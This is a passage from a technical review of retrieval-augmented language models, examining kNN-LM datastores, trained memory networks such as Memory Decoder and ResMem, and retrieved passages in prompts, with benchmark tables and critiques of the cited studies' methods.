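Khandelwal and colleagues concluded from examples that the datastore helps most with rare patterns such as facts and names. In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues tested this on every token of a test set. They used GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without Wikipedia pages, and a WikiText-103 datastore of about 117 million tokens. The standard test set contains few rare tokens, so they made a new one from the articles richest in word sequences that occur only once. The datastore lowered perplexity by 25% on the standard test set (from 14.37 to 10.74) but by only 9% on the new one (from 17.30 to 15.68). Rare tokens may not account for the whole difference, because the new test set also shares less text with the datastore, and overlap was the main source of the gain in Drozdov and colleagues' experiments.

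Nishida and colleagues then grouped the tokens by how often they occur in the datastore. For tokens with fewer than about 100,000 occurrences, the datastore gave the correct token a lower average probability than the base model did. The gap was widest below 1,000 occurrences. Only for the most common tokens did the datastore match or beat the base model. Four tokens illustrate the pattern:

| Correct token | Occurrences in datastore | Base model's probability | Datastore's probability | Token found among 1,024 neighbours |
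|---|---|---|---|---|
| "intoxicated" | 5 | 0.518 | 0.137 | 60% |
| "FreeBSD" | 6 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 52% |
| "recommendation" | 966 | 0.309 | 0.016 | 57% |
| "song" | 67,141 | 0.421 | 0.525 | 99% |

When the correct token was rare, with fewer than ten occurrences, the search missed it more than half the time, even with 1,024 neighbours. A missed token gets a datastore probability of zero. The keys of rare tokens are also more unevenly scattered, and the key nearest to one of them usually belongs to a different token. Compression distorts the keys of rare tokens more, although this distortion correlated weakly with the change in probability (−0.20).

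Even when the search succeeds, a rare token that occurs only five times in the datastore can fill at most five of the 1,024 neighbour places. For the token to receive half the datastore's probability, each of those five neighbours must have about 204 times the weight of each of the others. They must therefore be closer than the others by a distance of 5.3 at a temperature of 1, or 53 at a temperature of 10, which gave the best perplexity here. This is consistent with another finding by Nishida and colleagues, that raising the temperature widened the rare tokens' disadvantage. Changing the number of neighbours made little difference.

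These averages do not prove that the datastore raises perplexity on rare tokens. If a rare token occurs twice in the test text, the base model might give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, and the datastore 0.4 both times. The datastore's average is lower, at 0.40 against 0.45. But at a mixing weight of 0.25, the probabilities become 0.775 and 0.101. The first occurrence loses 0.15 nats of log probability and the second gains 4.6, so perplexity falls. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that their averages and perplexity need not agree exactly. They also suggest that the tokens that lost probability in Wang, Song and colleagues' study were mostly rare. This is plausible, but Nishida and colleagues averaged probabilities and did not count how many tokens lost probability.

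Part of the conflict with Khandelwal and colleagues arises because "rare" can describe either a word or its context. In one of the early examples, the context describes the first New Zealand rugby team to tour Britain and its "impact on the", and the next word is "development". The word is ordinary, but the context is almost unique, and the datastore gave the word a probability of 0.998, compared with 0.124 from the base model. Nishida and colleagues also checked rare contexts, by counting how often the preceding one to five tokens occur in the datastore, and found no special benefit for them. But this count would treat "impact on the" as a common context, even though the passage around it is rare.

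Some early examples from Khandelwal and colleagues do involve a rare name. For instance, the datastore gave "Carmen" a probability of 62.4% after "Bizet's", while the base model gave it 16.7%. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found similar cases in *Memory Decoder*, while training a small network to imitate a datastore. In a list of an actor's co-stars, the base model gave "Jacobi" 0.12% after "Derek", and the datastore gave it 9.39%. The base model did far better on the word "on" in "role on the television series", giving it 45.51% to the datastore's 8.07%. Khandelwal and colleagues chose examples where the datastore did much better, so these show that it can supply a rare fact, but not how often it does. Nishida and colleagues also studied tokens rather than whole names, and a rare name may consist of several common tokens.

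### Rare words in grammatical judgements

A datastore can still help with sentences that contain rare words. In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) tested models on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. They sorted the pairs by the average frequency of their content words. They tested GPT-2 XL and a version of GPT-2 small trained on 50 million words of the kind children hear and read, both with 16 neighbours and a mixing weight of 0.25.

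| Model | Grammatical feature | Rare words: base model | Rare words: with datastore | Common words: base model | Common words: with datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Subject–verb agreement | 71% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| GPT-2 XL | Wh-questions | 69% | 74% | 93% | 93% |
| GPT-2 XL | Relative clauses | 41% | 70% | 89% | 95% |
| Child-data model | Subject–verb agreement | 60% | 76% | 91% | 90% |
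| Child-data model | Wh-questions | 61% | 70% | 92% | 88% |
| Child-data model | Relative clauses | 48% | 65% | 88% | 89% |

Across the three features, accuracy on rare-word sentences rose by 15.3 points for GPT-2 XL (95% confidence interval 12.5 to 18.2) and by 14.0 points for the child-data model. Accuracy on common-word sentences changed by less than two points for both models. Common-word sentences had less room to improve, but the benefit was still significantly larger for rare words in a regression on the log-odds scale, which partly allows for this. The accuracy gap between rare-word and common-word sentences narrowed in every row of the table but did not close.

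The retrieved neighbours helped mainly when they shared the sentence's grammatical structure. For sentences with rare words, randomly chosen neighbours with the same structure did at least as well as the most similar neighbours without it. Searching by word meaning alone mostly gave no benefit or lowered accuracy. For rare words, using 16 neighbours beat using either 1 or 1,024 in every case, although 1,024 is a common choice for lowering perplexity.

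These results are compatible with those of Nishida and colleagues. In an agreement test, the rare word is often a noun, and the deciding word is often a common verb form such as "is" or "are". The datastore can supply the right common word in an unfamiliar sentence without predicting the rare noun any better. Liu and Kim did not test this explanation. They also chose their main settings partly because those settings worked well for rare words, so the gains may look larger than they would be on new sentences.

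### Why neighbours can be overconfident

The datastore usually puts nearly all its probability on one token, at least for larger base models. Cao and colleagues found that for GPT-2 large, the top token held 93.48% of the neighbour probability on average. Typically, only two or three of the 50,257 vocabulary tokens had any probability. For GPT-2 small, with the same number of neighbours, the top token held about 50%.

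One cause is that only the k nearest neighbours are kept, which excludes most of the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these neighbours also share the same next token, so their weights add up. Cao and colleagues add that larger models separate contexts more sharply and have longer hidden vectors, which exaggerate differences in distance. The exponential in the formula then magnifies those differences. In the rugby example, the best neighbour received a weight of 0.998, while another, about a different team's "big impact on the" district, received 0.00012. At a temperature of 1, a difference in distance of only 9 produces that ratio.

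The formula also ignores how good the best match is. Suppose every neighbour were further away by the same amount c. Each weight would shrink by the same factor, which cancels:

exp(−(dᵢ + c) / t) ÷ [sum of exp(−(dⱼ + c) / t)] = exp(−dᵢ / t) ÷ [sum of exp(−dⱼ / t)]

The datastore's probabilities depend only on how much closer some neighbours are than others. If the datastore has nothing on a subject, the search still returns k neighbours, and the closest one can receive almost all the probability even if it is far away.

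A top probability of 93% would be justified if that token were correct 93% of the time, but Cao and colleagues do not report how often it is correct. Some of the confidence is certainly misplaced, because the datastore sometimes assigns the correct token zero probability. Xu and colleagues report infinite perplexity for the datastore without the base model, though a single such miss is enough to make perplexity infinite.

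Wrong neighbours can do more harm when the datastore concentrates its probability on one token. If it gives a rival token a probability of 0.93, it can give the base model's first choice at most 0.07, so the datastore's lead D is between 0.86 and 0.93. At a mixing weight of 0.1, that can overturn a base-model lead of about 0.1, close to the maximum of 0.11. If the datastore gave the rival 0.5 and the first choice 0.2, it could overturn a lead of only 0.03. A higher temperature reduces this risk. Cao and colleagues set the temperature to 13 for the two larger GPT-2 models and 1 for the two smaller ones.

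### Wrong answers from plausible neighbours

Geng and colleagues published several questions that the base model answered correctly and the kNN-LM got wrong. For each one they show three of the retrieved contexts and the token that followed each:

| Question | Base model's answer | Retrieved tokens | Answer with datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which actor was in both *Stargate SG-1* and an episode of *Twin Peaks*? | Don S. Davis | "Christopher", "Jack", "Michael" | Michael Shanks |
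| What is the largest supermarket chain in the UK? | Tesco | "Asda", "Tesco", "Morris" | Asda |
| Which four-engine bomber, introduced in 1938, is kept at an airport near Houston? | The B-17 Flying Fortress | "17", "25", "25" | The B-25 Mitchell |
| Who is older, Annie Morton or Terry Richardson? | Terry Richardson | "Gilliam", "Gilliam", "Hend" | Terry Gilliam |
| How many instruments are three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets? | 11 | "10", "10", "14" | 10 |

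In the *Stargate* question, the neighbours match only one of the question's two conditions. All three contexts concern *Stargate SG-1*, and none mentions *Twin Peaks*. One is a cast list that continues with "Michael". Each neighbour contributes its token separately, so no step keeps only the actors who meet both conditions. Once "Michael" is in the answer, "Shanks" is the natural next word.

The supermarket error comes from a similar context that states a different fact. A news story calls Asda a "supermarket giant", which is close in meaning to "largest supermarket" but does not say that Asda is the largest. The correct token was also among the retrieved neighbours, after a phrase about the "Big Four supermarkets", but the weighting favoured the wrong one.

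In the bomber example, a frequent name replaces the right one. All three retrieved contexts end in "B-", and two of them continue with "25", though neither of those two passages has anything to do with a four-engine aircraft from 1938. Under the usual F1 rules, that one changed token lowers the score against the reference "American Boeing B-17 Flying Fortress" from 0.75 for the base model's answer to 0 for "The B-25 Mitchell". The question about Terry Richardson goes wrong in a similar way, because the retrieved news text pairs "Terry" with "Gilliam", a surname that isn't in the question.

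In the question about counting instruments, the neighbours supply only the right kind of token. Their contexts come from exercises about planning a route and counting passwords, and each continues with a number that answers a different problem. To reach 11, the system has to decide which objects are instruments and add up their quantities, which it can't do for a new list by copying a stored next token.

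These examples show that each kind of error occurs, but not how often. Geng and colleagues chose cases in which retrieval made a correct answer wrong. Retrieval must also have corrected some wrong answers, since most of the net changes in their benchmark scores were small and some were gains. A random sample of all the changed answers, including those that improved, would show which mechanism matters most.

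The cause of each error in the examples is also partly uncertain. Three contexts are a tiny fraction of the 1,600 or 2,048 neighbours the system used, and Geng and colleagues give no probabilities for them. Their mixing weights were 0.1 or 0.2, so if the system always took the most probable token, the base model's original choice must have led the replacement by less than 0.25 in probability wherever the answer changed. Such a small lead is plausible for an actor's first name but more surprising for "Richardson", because the model had just read the full name in the question.

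Retrieval can also correct an answer by accident. One film review in the sentiment tests reads "humorous, artsy, and even cute, in an off-kilter, dark, vaguely disturbing way". Its label is positive, but Llama-2 classified it as negative without retrieval. The Wiki datastore returned passages about people's tone of voice, followed by "bitter", "fun" and "honest", and the answer stayed negative. The Math datastore returned a passage on coding survey data, in which higher scores indicate a more "positive" response, and a remark about a theorem that is neither bad nor "good". Neither passage was related to the review, but the answer changed to positive, which was correct.

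Geng and colleagues call this result coincidental. They used it to explain why mathematics text helped with sentiment, but their published scores show no such consistent gain. Their preprint also concludes that correct kNN-LM answers "often" result from spurious correlations, but establishing that would require counting such cases.

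## Comparisons using a full Wikipedia datastore and networks trained to imitate it

Geng and colleagues found benchmark losses using a datastore that lacked more than 99% of Wikipedia's articles. Wei and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B a datastore built from all of Wikipedia as of 2021, which held about 5 billion tokens, some 35 times as much Wikipedia text as the earlier one. The losses on Wikipedia questions almost disappeared, but the gains were small. A network trained to imitate the datastore did considerably better than the datastore, though it also had more favourable settings.

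### Five question-answering benchmarks

Two of the five benchmarks, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, also appeared in the earlier study. WebQuestions consists of popular search queries and TriviaQA of quiz questions. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer with a common misconception, and its score is based on the probabilities a model assigns to true and false answers. The kNN-LM had a mixing weight of 0.1 and a temperature of 10. For the prompt-based system, the retrieval model BGE selected five passages per question.

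| System | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B alone | 23.18 | 32.09 | 56.91 | 29.16 | 22.72 | 32.81 |
| with kNN-LM datastore | 23.16 | 33.46 | 57.31 | 29.22 | 22.66 | 33.16 |
| with passages in the prompt | 14.60 | 36.71 | 62.20 | 31.59 | 19.60 | 32.94 |
| with trained memory | 27.04 | 36.61 | 57.50 | 30.04 | 25.69 | 35.38 |
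| Mistral-7B alone | 20.63 | 29.28 | 57.65 | 32.09 | 20.96 | 32.12 |
| with kNN-LM datastore | 21.05 | 30.51 | 57.77 | 32.33 | 21.20 | 32.57 |
| with passages in the prompt | 22.56 | 24.90 | 54.21 | 35.47 | 29.77 | 33.38 |
| with trained memory | 25.20 | 37.45 | 60.99 | 32.54 | 24.14 | 36.06 |

The kNN-LM raised the average by 0.35 points for Llama-2 and 0.45 for Mistral. More than half of each gain came from WebQuestions. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where the answers are in Wikipedia, every score stayed within half a point of the base model's.

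Mistral allows a more direct comparison between the full Wikipedia datastore and the mostly-news one, because both studies used the same mixing weight and temperature for it. Mistral lost 0.05 points on Natural Questions and 0.16 on HotpotQA with the mostly-news datastore, but gained 0.42 and 0.24 with all of Wikipedia. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they suggest that missing text was at most a minor reason for the poor results. Llama-2's losses shrank from 0.65 and 0.19 points to 0.02 and 0.06 with Wikipedia, but its mixing weight was half as large, so the datastore had less influence.

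A weight of 0.1 limits any datastore's effect, but that does not fully explain these results. Llama-3's score on Natural Questions nearly doubled in the answer-supplied test, which apparently used the same weight. The neighbours from ordinary Wikipedia articles evidently gave the correct token much less support than a stored copy of the question and its answer did. An article may state the fact in a sentence worded very differently from the question, so the search can miss it.

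Wei and colleagues describe their scores as exact match, but they are probably token F1. Their base-model scores on Natural Questions and HotpotQA match those of Geng and colleagues to two decimal places, and Geng and colleagues describe theirs as token F1. Two of Wei and colleagues' other scores on Natural Questions, 22.56 and 17.88, cannot be exact-match percentages, because no whole number of correct answers out of 3,610 gives either score. If the base-model scores were instead copied from Geng and colleagues and the rest were measured differently, the gains and losses would be unreliable.

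### Passages in the prompt had much larger effects

Placing passages in the prompt changed a score by 4.6 points on average, about eleven times as much as the kNN-LM did. The direction depended on the model. On four of the five benchmarks, the passages helped one model and hurt the other:

| Benchmark | Llama-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | −8.58 | +1.93 |
| WebQuestions | +4.62 | −4.38 |
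| TriviaQA | +5.29 | −3.44 |
| TruthfulQA | +2.43 | +3.38 |
| HotpotQA | −3.12 | +8.81 |

BGE chooses passages by comparing them with the question, regardless of which model reads them, so both models presumably received the same passages. If so, the difference must come from how the models used them or from the form of the prompt. Llama-2's average gain of 0.13 points hides changes of up to 8.58 points in its individual scores.

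Wei and colleagues blame distracting details in the passages, and show several questions that the prompt-based system answered wrongly despite retrieving relevant text. They chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is. The wording or length of the answers may also have changed. When Wei and colleagues trained all of Llama-2's weights further on Wikipedia, the scores followed a similar pattern, falling 10.28 points on Natural Questions and rising 1.90 on TriviaQA. They attribute such losses to forgetting, which would not explain the gain on TriviaQA. A model that had begun to write longer answers could score lower on one benchmark even if it had lost no knowledge.

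### How a network learns to imitate a datastore

To make a trained memory, Wei and colleagues first built an ordinary kNN-LM datastore. For each position in the training text, they searched the datastore for neighbours of the context and saved the resulting probabilities. They excluded the position itself from the search, since it would be its own closest match and reveal the next token. They then trained a network of about a billion parameters to reproduce the saved probabilities.

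The training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

loss = α · KL(p_kNN ‖ p_mem) + (1 − α) · [ −log p_mem(actual next token) ]

Here p_mem is the memory's distribution, and α is the share of the loss that comes from imitation. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the memory is from the neighbours' distribution:

KL(p_kNN ‖ p_mem) = sum over tokens y of p_kNN(y) · log[ p_kNN(y) / p_mem(y) ]

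It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The second term is the usual language-model training loss, which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the actual next token.

Han and colleagues show that, for losses of this form, training on the two terms together is equivalent to training on a single blended target. The target gives each token α times its neighbour probability and adds 1 − α to the actual next token. Wei and colleagues used α = 0.4, so the actual next token always receives at least 0.6. Suppose a training sentence continues with "Ouse", but the neighbours give "Ouse" only 0.1 and "founded" 0.5. The blended target is 0.64 for "Ouse" and 0.20 for "founded", so the memory learns to favour "Ouse" even though the neighbours favoured "founded".

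### Why the imitation can beat the original

The blended target is one reason a trained memory might outperform the datastore it imitates. Training partly corrects the neighbours' mistakes, whereas a kNN-LM adds them directly to its predictions. Wei and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 1 with GPT-2 models and got the lowest perplexity at 0.4, so both parts of the loss seem to help. An earlier network by Chiang and colleagues, trained only on the stored next tokens, did worse than the datastore on Wikipedia text.

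A trained memory also gives every token some probability, even those that a search would have missed. Wei and colleagues counted how many of the most probable tokens were needed to cover 99% of the probability. The average was 617 for the base model, 126 for the retrieved neighbours and 308 for the trained memory.

The KL term penalises this wider spread only lightly. Suppose the neighbours give "Ouse" 0.9 and "Foss" 0.1. A memory that gives them 0.8 and 0.1, and puts the remaining 0.1 on unrelated tokens, has a divergence of 0.11. A memory that gives them 0.999 and 0.001 has a divergence of 0.37, even though it puts nothing on unrelated tokens. The measure mainly penalises a memory for giving too little probability to tokens that the neighbours support. Tokens with a neighbour probability of zero contribute nothing to the formula, although Cao and colleagues, who trained their memory with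 a similar loss, attribute its success to a heavy penalty on probability placed on such tokens. In their experiments, KL still worked better than the four alternatives they tried.

Wei and colleagues also compared the three sources on individual tokens from Wikipedia articles:

| Correct next token | Base model | Datastore | Trained memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bradley", a general's surname | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
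| "Mexico", where a song reached number ten | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| "in", before "other places like Malta" | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| "and", between "trenches" and "pillboxes" | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.53 |

The memory predicted names well without losing accuracy on common words, where the datastore failed in these examples. In the list of co-stars discussed earlier, Cao and colleagues' memory gave "Jacobi" a probability of 68.94%, compared with 9.39% from the datastore. A memory that only imitated its datastore could not assign the name so much more probability. If such sentences were in the training text, the ordinary next-token loss would have trained the memory to predict these continuations directly, but neither paper reports whether they were.

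### How much of the memory's advantage comes from its settings?

Wei and colleagues' trained memory raised the scores of both Llama-2 and Mistral on all five benchmarks, by an average of 2.57 points for Llama-2 and 3.94 for Mistral. The kNN-LM's average gain was less than half a point. But they tuned the memory's mixing weight on validation questions from each benchmark, while the kNN-LM used a weight of 0.1 on all of them. The memory also added about a billion trained parameters.

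Their results on HaluEval show that the weight matters a great deal. In this benchmark, a model judges whether a text contains invented facts, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Task | Mistral alone | Memory, weight 0.1 | Memory, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 57.18 | 56.80 | 64.07 (at 0.45) |
| Question answering | 53.99 | 59.86 | 66.86 (at 0.55) |
| Summarisation | 50.27 | 50.92 | 52.41 (at 0.35) |

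The paper's main results swap the best scores for dialogue and question answering. At the kNN-LM's weight, the memory slightly lowered the dialogue score and achieved less than half of its best gain on question answering. At a weight of 0.45, the memory can overturn a base-model lead of up to 0.82, compared with 0.11 at the kNN-LM's weight. Tuning the kNN-LM's weight might also have improved its scores, or it might have reduced the weight to zero, as it did on Natural Questions with the mostly-news datastore. Without that test, the five benchmarks don't show how much the memory improves on the kNN-LM.

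On the nine classification tasks, a memory trained on Geng and colleagues' news, Wikipedia and review text raised Mistral's average from 67.86 to 73.07 and improved all nine scores. The kNN-LM raised the average to 68.50, and putting passages in the prompt raised it to 70.79. However, Geng and colleagues measured an average of 73.1 for Mistral without any datastore, on the same tasks with the same scoring rule. On customer reviews alone, Mistral scored 62.30 in one study and 81.90 in the other. Differences in the prompts or label words could cause this gap, and some of the memory's gain may come from compensating for a poor setup.

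### An independent test found smaller gains

Han and colleagues followed the published procedure to train the same kind of memory on all of Wikipedia. After subtracting the answers it spoiled from those it corrected, they found a net gain of only 0.39 points for Mistral-7B, about a tenth of the average gain that Wei and colleagues report for the same base model.

The two figures are not directly comparable. Han and colleagues replaced TruthfulQA with PopQA, a set of questions about more and less famous subjects, and weighted every question equally instead of averaging over benchmarks. They trained the memory for one pass through the text, while Wei and colleagues list five passes. Han and colleagues also had a rival method to promote. But theirs is the only test here by researchers who did not design the memory, and it suggests that the published gains depend heavily on the setup.

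They criticize training a memory only to match the neighbours, because this ignores the base model's predictions until the two are mixed. Such a memory can imitate the neighbours well and still overturn answers that the base model had right. Their alternative, ResMem, trains the memory in combination with the frozen base model. The target comes from the same base model after it has read passages retrieved for the text, so the memory learns what reading them would have changed. It has little to learn where the base model already agrees with the target.

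ResMem corrected 11% more wrong answers than the neighbour-trained memory and made 21% fewer right answers wrong. It raised average exact match from 25.91% to 26.74% and F1 from 32.83 to 34.48. These gains are modest for 1.5 billion additional parameters, but they show that a memory's training target affects how often it makes right answers wrong.

### Memory Decoder and the value of a second network

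Wei and colleagues' memory takes a hidden vector from one base model as input, so it works only with that model. Cao and colleagues' version, Memory Decoder, is a small transformer that reads the text itself, so it works with any base model that uses the same tokenizer. A single memory with 0.5 billion parameters lowered perplexity on medical, financial and legal text for Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

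To isolate the effect of imitation, Cao and colleagues also trained a control network on the same text with the ordinary next-token loss, and mixed its predictions with the base model's in the same way. The table shows perplexities on WikiText-103. Both attached networks have 124 million parameters.

| Base model | Alone | kNN-LM | Ordinary network attached | Memory Decoder attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
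| GPT-2 small | 24.89 | 15.62 | 15.95 | 13.36 |
| GPT-2 medium | 18.29 | 12.95 | 14.26 | 12.25 |
| GPT-2 large | 15.80 | 12.21 | 13.13 | 11.53 |
| GPT-2 XL | 14.39 | 11.30 | 12.30 | 10.93 |

The ordinary network achieved 70% of the average improvement, so most of the benefit comes from adding a network trained on the right kind of text. The other 30% comes from imitating the neighbours. Xu and colleagues similarly found that averaging two ordinary models could match a datastore. Memory Decoder also beat the kNN-LM in every row, but its settings again gave it an advantage. Its mixing weight was tuned for each model and ranged from 0.55 to 0.80, while the kNN-LM's was 0.25.

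Memory Decoder's gains on benchmarks are less convincing. Average accuracy on the nine classification tasks was 67.45% for the base model, 67.24% with a kNN-LM datastore and 69.79% with Memory Decoder. Three quarters of Memory Decoder's improvement over the base model came from CommitmentBank, an entailment test with only 56 items, where it got nine more answers right. The average gain on the other eight tasks was 0.6 points.

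Cao and colleagues' first preprint lists knowledge-intensive question answering among its experiments, but the revised paper contains no such results. Han and colleagues tested Memory Decoder on knowledge questions. When they trained all the memories on the same targets, Memory Decoder scored below both ResMem and the design that reads the base model's hidden vector.

### Neighbours from 207 billion tokens

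In July 2026, some of the same researchers tested the approach with a datastore about 40 times the size of the Wikipedia one. In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) drew neighbours from 207 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other text. They compressed each hidden vector from 4,096 numbers to 256, divided the index among many machines and kept about 65 token probabilities for each position.

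They trained memories with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and attached them to Pythia models of the same sizes. The table shows the average over 17 benchmarks and some individual results.

| Benchmark | 1.4B | with memory | 2.8B | with memory | 6.9B | with memory | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 | 32.76 | 34.36 | 33.89 | 35.49 | 36.30 | 37.79 | 37.24 |
| TriviaQA | 8.49 | 10.08 | 8.30 | 17.11 | 22.21 | 25.58 | 26.80 |
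| Natural Questions | 2.80 | 3.88 | 3.82 | 5.15 | 4.68 | 6.32 | 6.32 |
| HotpotQA | 6.75 | 8.44 | 8.83 | 9.49 | 8.97 | 11.78 | 11.11 |
| ARC-Challenge | 27.39 | 27.56 | 30.03 | 30.29 | 33.11 | 35.67 | 33.45 |
| WinoGrande | 56.12 | 59.43 | 58.56 | 61.25 | 62.98 | 64.72 | 65.59 |
| MMLU | 23.76 | 24.75 | 24.72 | 24.87 | 26.26 | 26.95 | 25.67 |
| TruthfulQA | 30.63 | 30.46 | 28.47 | 27.92 | 28.49 | 27.81 | 26.91 |

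Scores rose in 47 of the 51 combinations of benchmark and model size, stayed the same in one, and fell in three, all on TruthfulQA. Geng and colleagues found almost the reverse with nearest-neighbour search, where knowledge scores fell in 35 of 36 comparisons. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average over 13 of the benchmarks still rose by 1.22 to 1.62 points.

One of the 47 gains cannot be due to the memory. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's score on the logic benchmark LogiQA rose from 21.66 to 21.97, even though its tuned weight was zero, which switches the memory off. Wei and colleagues mention small differences between separate runs of the base model, which presumably explain this gain.

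At the other extreme, the tuned weight was 1 in seven of the 45 cases with a single listed value, so the output came entirely from the memory. One of these cases is the largest gain in the table, from 8.30 to 17.11 on TriviaQA with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. That base model's score was unusually low, below that of the model half its size. At the other two sizes, TriviaQA scores rose by 1.59 and 3.37 points.

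On the six benchmarks that Wei and colleagues examined in detail, the gains did not depend on finely tuned weights. They tried 20 weights from 0.05 to 1 at each of the three model sizes. In 17 of the 18 combinations of benchmark and model size, every weight gave a better score than using no memory.

### Memory or a larger model?

A model with an added network should be compared with a larger base model as well as with the same model alone. A 1.4-billion-parameter model with an added memory of the same size averaged 34.36, while an ordinary Pythia model with the same total, 2.8 billion parameters, averaged 33.89. Wei and colleagues conclude that adding memory makes better use of parameters than enlarging the base model.

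The pair's 0.47-point lead is fragile. The larger base model did better on five of the seven general benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge (30.03 to 27.56). Much of the pair's advantage came from TruthfulQA and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. All the Pythia models score about 25% on GPQA, the same as guessing among four options. The memory lowered the score on TruthfulQA, and the pair led there only because the smaller Pythia model outscores the larger one without it. Excluding these two benchmarks, the pair's lead is about 0.2 points.

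The training compute is not quite equal either. Each memory starts as a copy of the trained Pythia model of its size and then trains on another 300 billion tokens, so it has trained on twice as much text as the larger base model. The stated budget also leaves out the compute used to find the neighbours. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. Computing the 207 billion hidden vectors with Pythia-6.9B therefore takes about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations, slightly more than the 2.5 × 10²¹ needed to train the 1.4-billion-parameter memory.

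In another comparison, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model's score rose from 29.86 to 37.34 when Wei and colleagues attached the 6.9-billion-parameter memory, just above the 12-billion-parameter model's 37.24. But the network that became the memory already scored 36.30 before its additional training, so the combined system improved on that network by only about one point.

A control like Cao and colleagues' would show whether imitating neighbours caused these gains or whether 300 billion more tokens of ordinary training would have helped as much. Wei and colleagues ran such a control only for memories specialised in one field. The Pythia models are also a weak test of whether the method is useful, because they date from 2023 and the largest pair answered only 6.32% of Natural Questions correctly. On MMLU and GPQA they score close to chance, so small changes there provide little evidence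 about knowledge or reasoning.

### Memories for biology and law

The specialised memories had much stronger base models, the Qwen3 family with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Memories with 1.7 billion parameters raised the average over biology, law and finance benchmarks by 9 to 10 points at every size. The control covers two of the three fields:

| Benchmark | Base model | Alone | Ordinary network attached | Memory attached |
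|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Qwen3-1.7B | 5.39 | 13.00 | 23.21 |
| Biology | Qwen3-8B | 4.82 | 11.31 | 20.02 |
| Law | Qwen3-1.7B | 26.86 | 29.10 | 30.78 |
| Law | Qwen3-8B | 32.67 | 37.98 | 41.91 |

The ordinary network, which had the same size, training text and computing budget, accounted for 43% of the gain in biology and 57% in law. Imitating neighbours therefore raised benchmark scores beyond the effect of adding a second network trained on the same text.

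The biology result is weak evidence about questions unlike those in the training text. Wei and colleagues trained that memory on the benchmark's own instruction dataset, so it could learn the form of the tasks and their typical answers as well as facts about biology. The base models scored about 5, partly because they often did not answer in the expected form, although the evaluation allowed some variation. For law, they trained the memory on a separate collection of legal instructions, and its advantage over retrieval was smaller. With the 14-billion-parameter base model, putting five passages in the prompt scored 44.38 and using the memory scored 44.42.

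Imitating neighbours also made the network more likely to reproduce its training text. Given the start of an answer from the biology training data, the memory reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for the ordinary network. It correctly restored a hidden four-word phrase in 56.5% of cases, compared with 22.6%. Such recall can help when a test resembles the training data, but it is a drawback for a developer who wants to keep copyrighted or private text out of the weights.

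## Putting retrieved passages in the prompt: the effect of datastore size and content

A model given retrieved passages in its prompt can compare them, combine facts from several or ignore a useless one. One search using the question is usually enough for the whole answer. The datastore also needs only one vector for each passage of, say, 256 words, instead of one for each token. Researchers have therefore been able to test datastores more than 2,000 times as large as the 610-million-token one that Geng and colleagues used.

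### A datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens

*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced MassiveDS, a datastore built from public text. About 83% of it is general web text, and the rest includes books, scientific papers, Wikipedia, forum posts, code and mathematics. An earlier system, RETRO, searched about 1.7 trillion tokens of proprietary text, but its developers used the full collection only to test text prediction. The MassiveDS experiments were the first open study of benchmark scores at this scale.

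Shao and colleagues searched the full datastore once, because building a separate index for every datastore size would have taken too much compute. They kept the best 1,000 passages for each question and, to simulate a smaller datastore, randomly deleted each passage with a fixed probability. The best three remaining passages are the ones that a search would have returned if the whole datastore had been reduced in the same way. Even at 1% of full size, about ten of the 1,000 passages remain on average, so there are almost always at least three. The prompt contained these three passages, then five worked examples, then the question.

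The table gives scores for Llama-2-7B with all of MassiveDS and with some of its parts. MedQA consists of questions from medical exams.

| Datastore | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 26.6 | 45.8 | 36.6 |
| Wikipedia (2018) | 72.6 | 34.6 | 48.3 | 38.5 |
| Books | 70.5 | 28.0 | 48.3 | 39.8 |
| Mathematics | 65.5 | 26.4 | 47.5 | 36.5 |
| arXiv papers | 62.3 | 26.4 | 45.6 | 36.9 |
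| All of MassiveDS | 77.0 | 34.6 | 49.3 | 39.4 |

As the datastore grew, scores on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and MMLU rose steadily for Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, Llama-2-7B with a datastore of fewer than 100 billion tokens outscored both of the other models without retrieval. On MMLU, retrieval never made a smaller model outscore a larger one. On MedQA, only Llama-2-7B clearly benefited from a larger datastore.

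The steady rise on Natural Questions may come more from added Wikipedia articles than from the datastore's overall size. Annotators took the answers from Wikipedia as it stood in 2018, and retrieving from that version alone scored 34.6, the same as retrieving from all of MassiveDS. Sampling a tenth of the datastore also removes nine tenths of Wikipedia, so the growth curve partly reflects how many of the articles containing the answers remain. On TriviaQA, however, the full datastore beat Wikipedia alone by more than four points.

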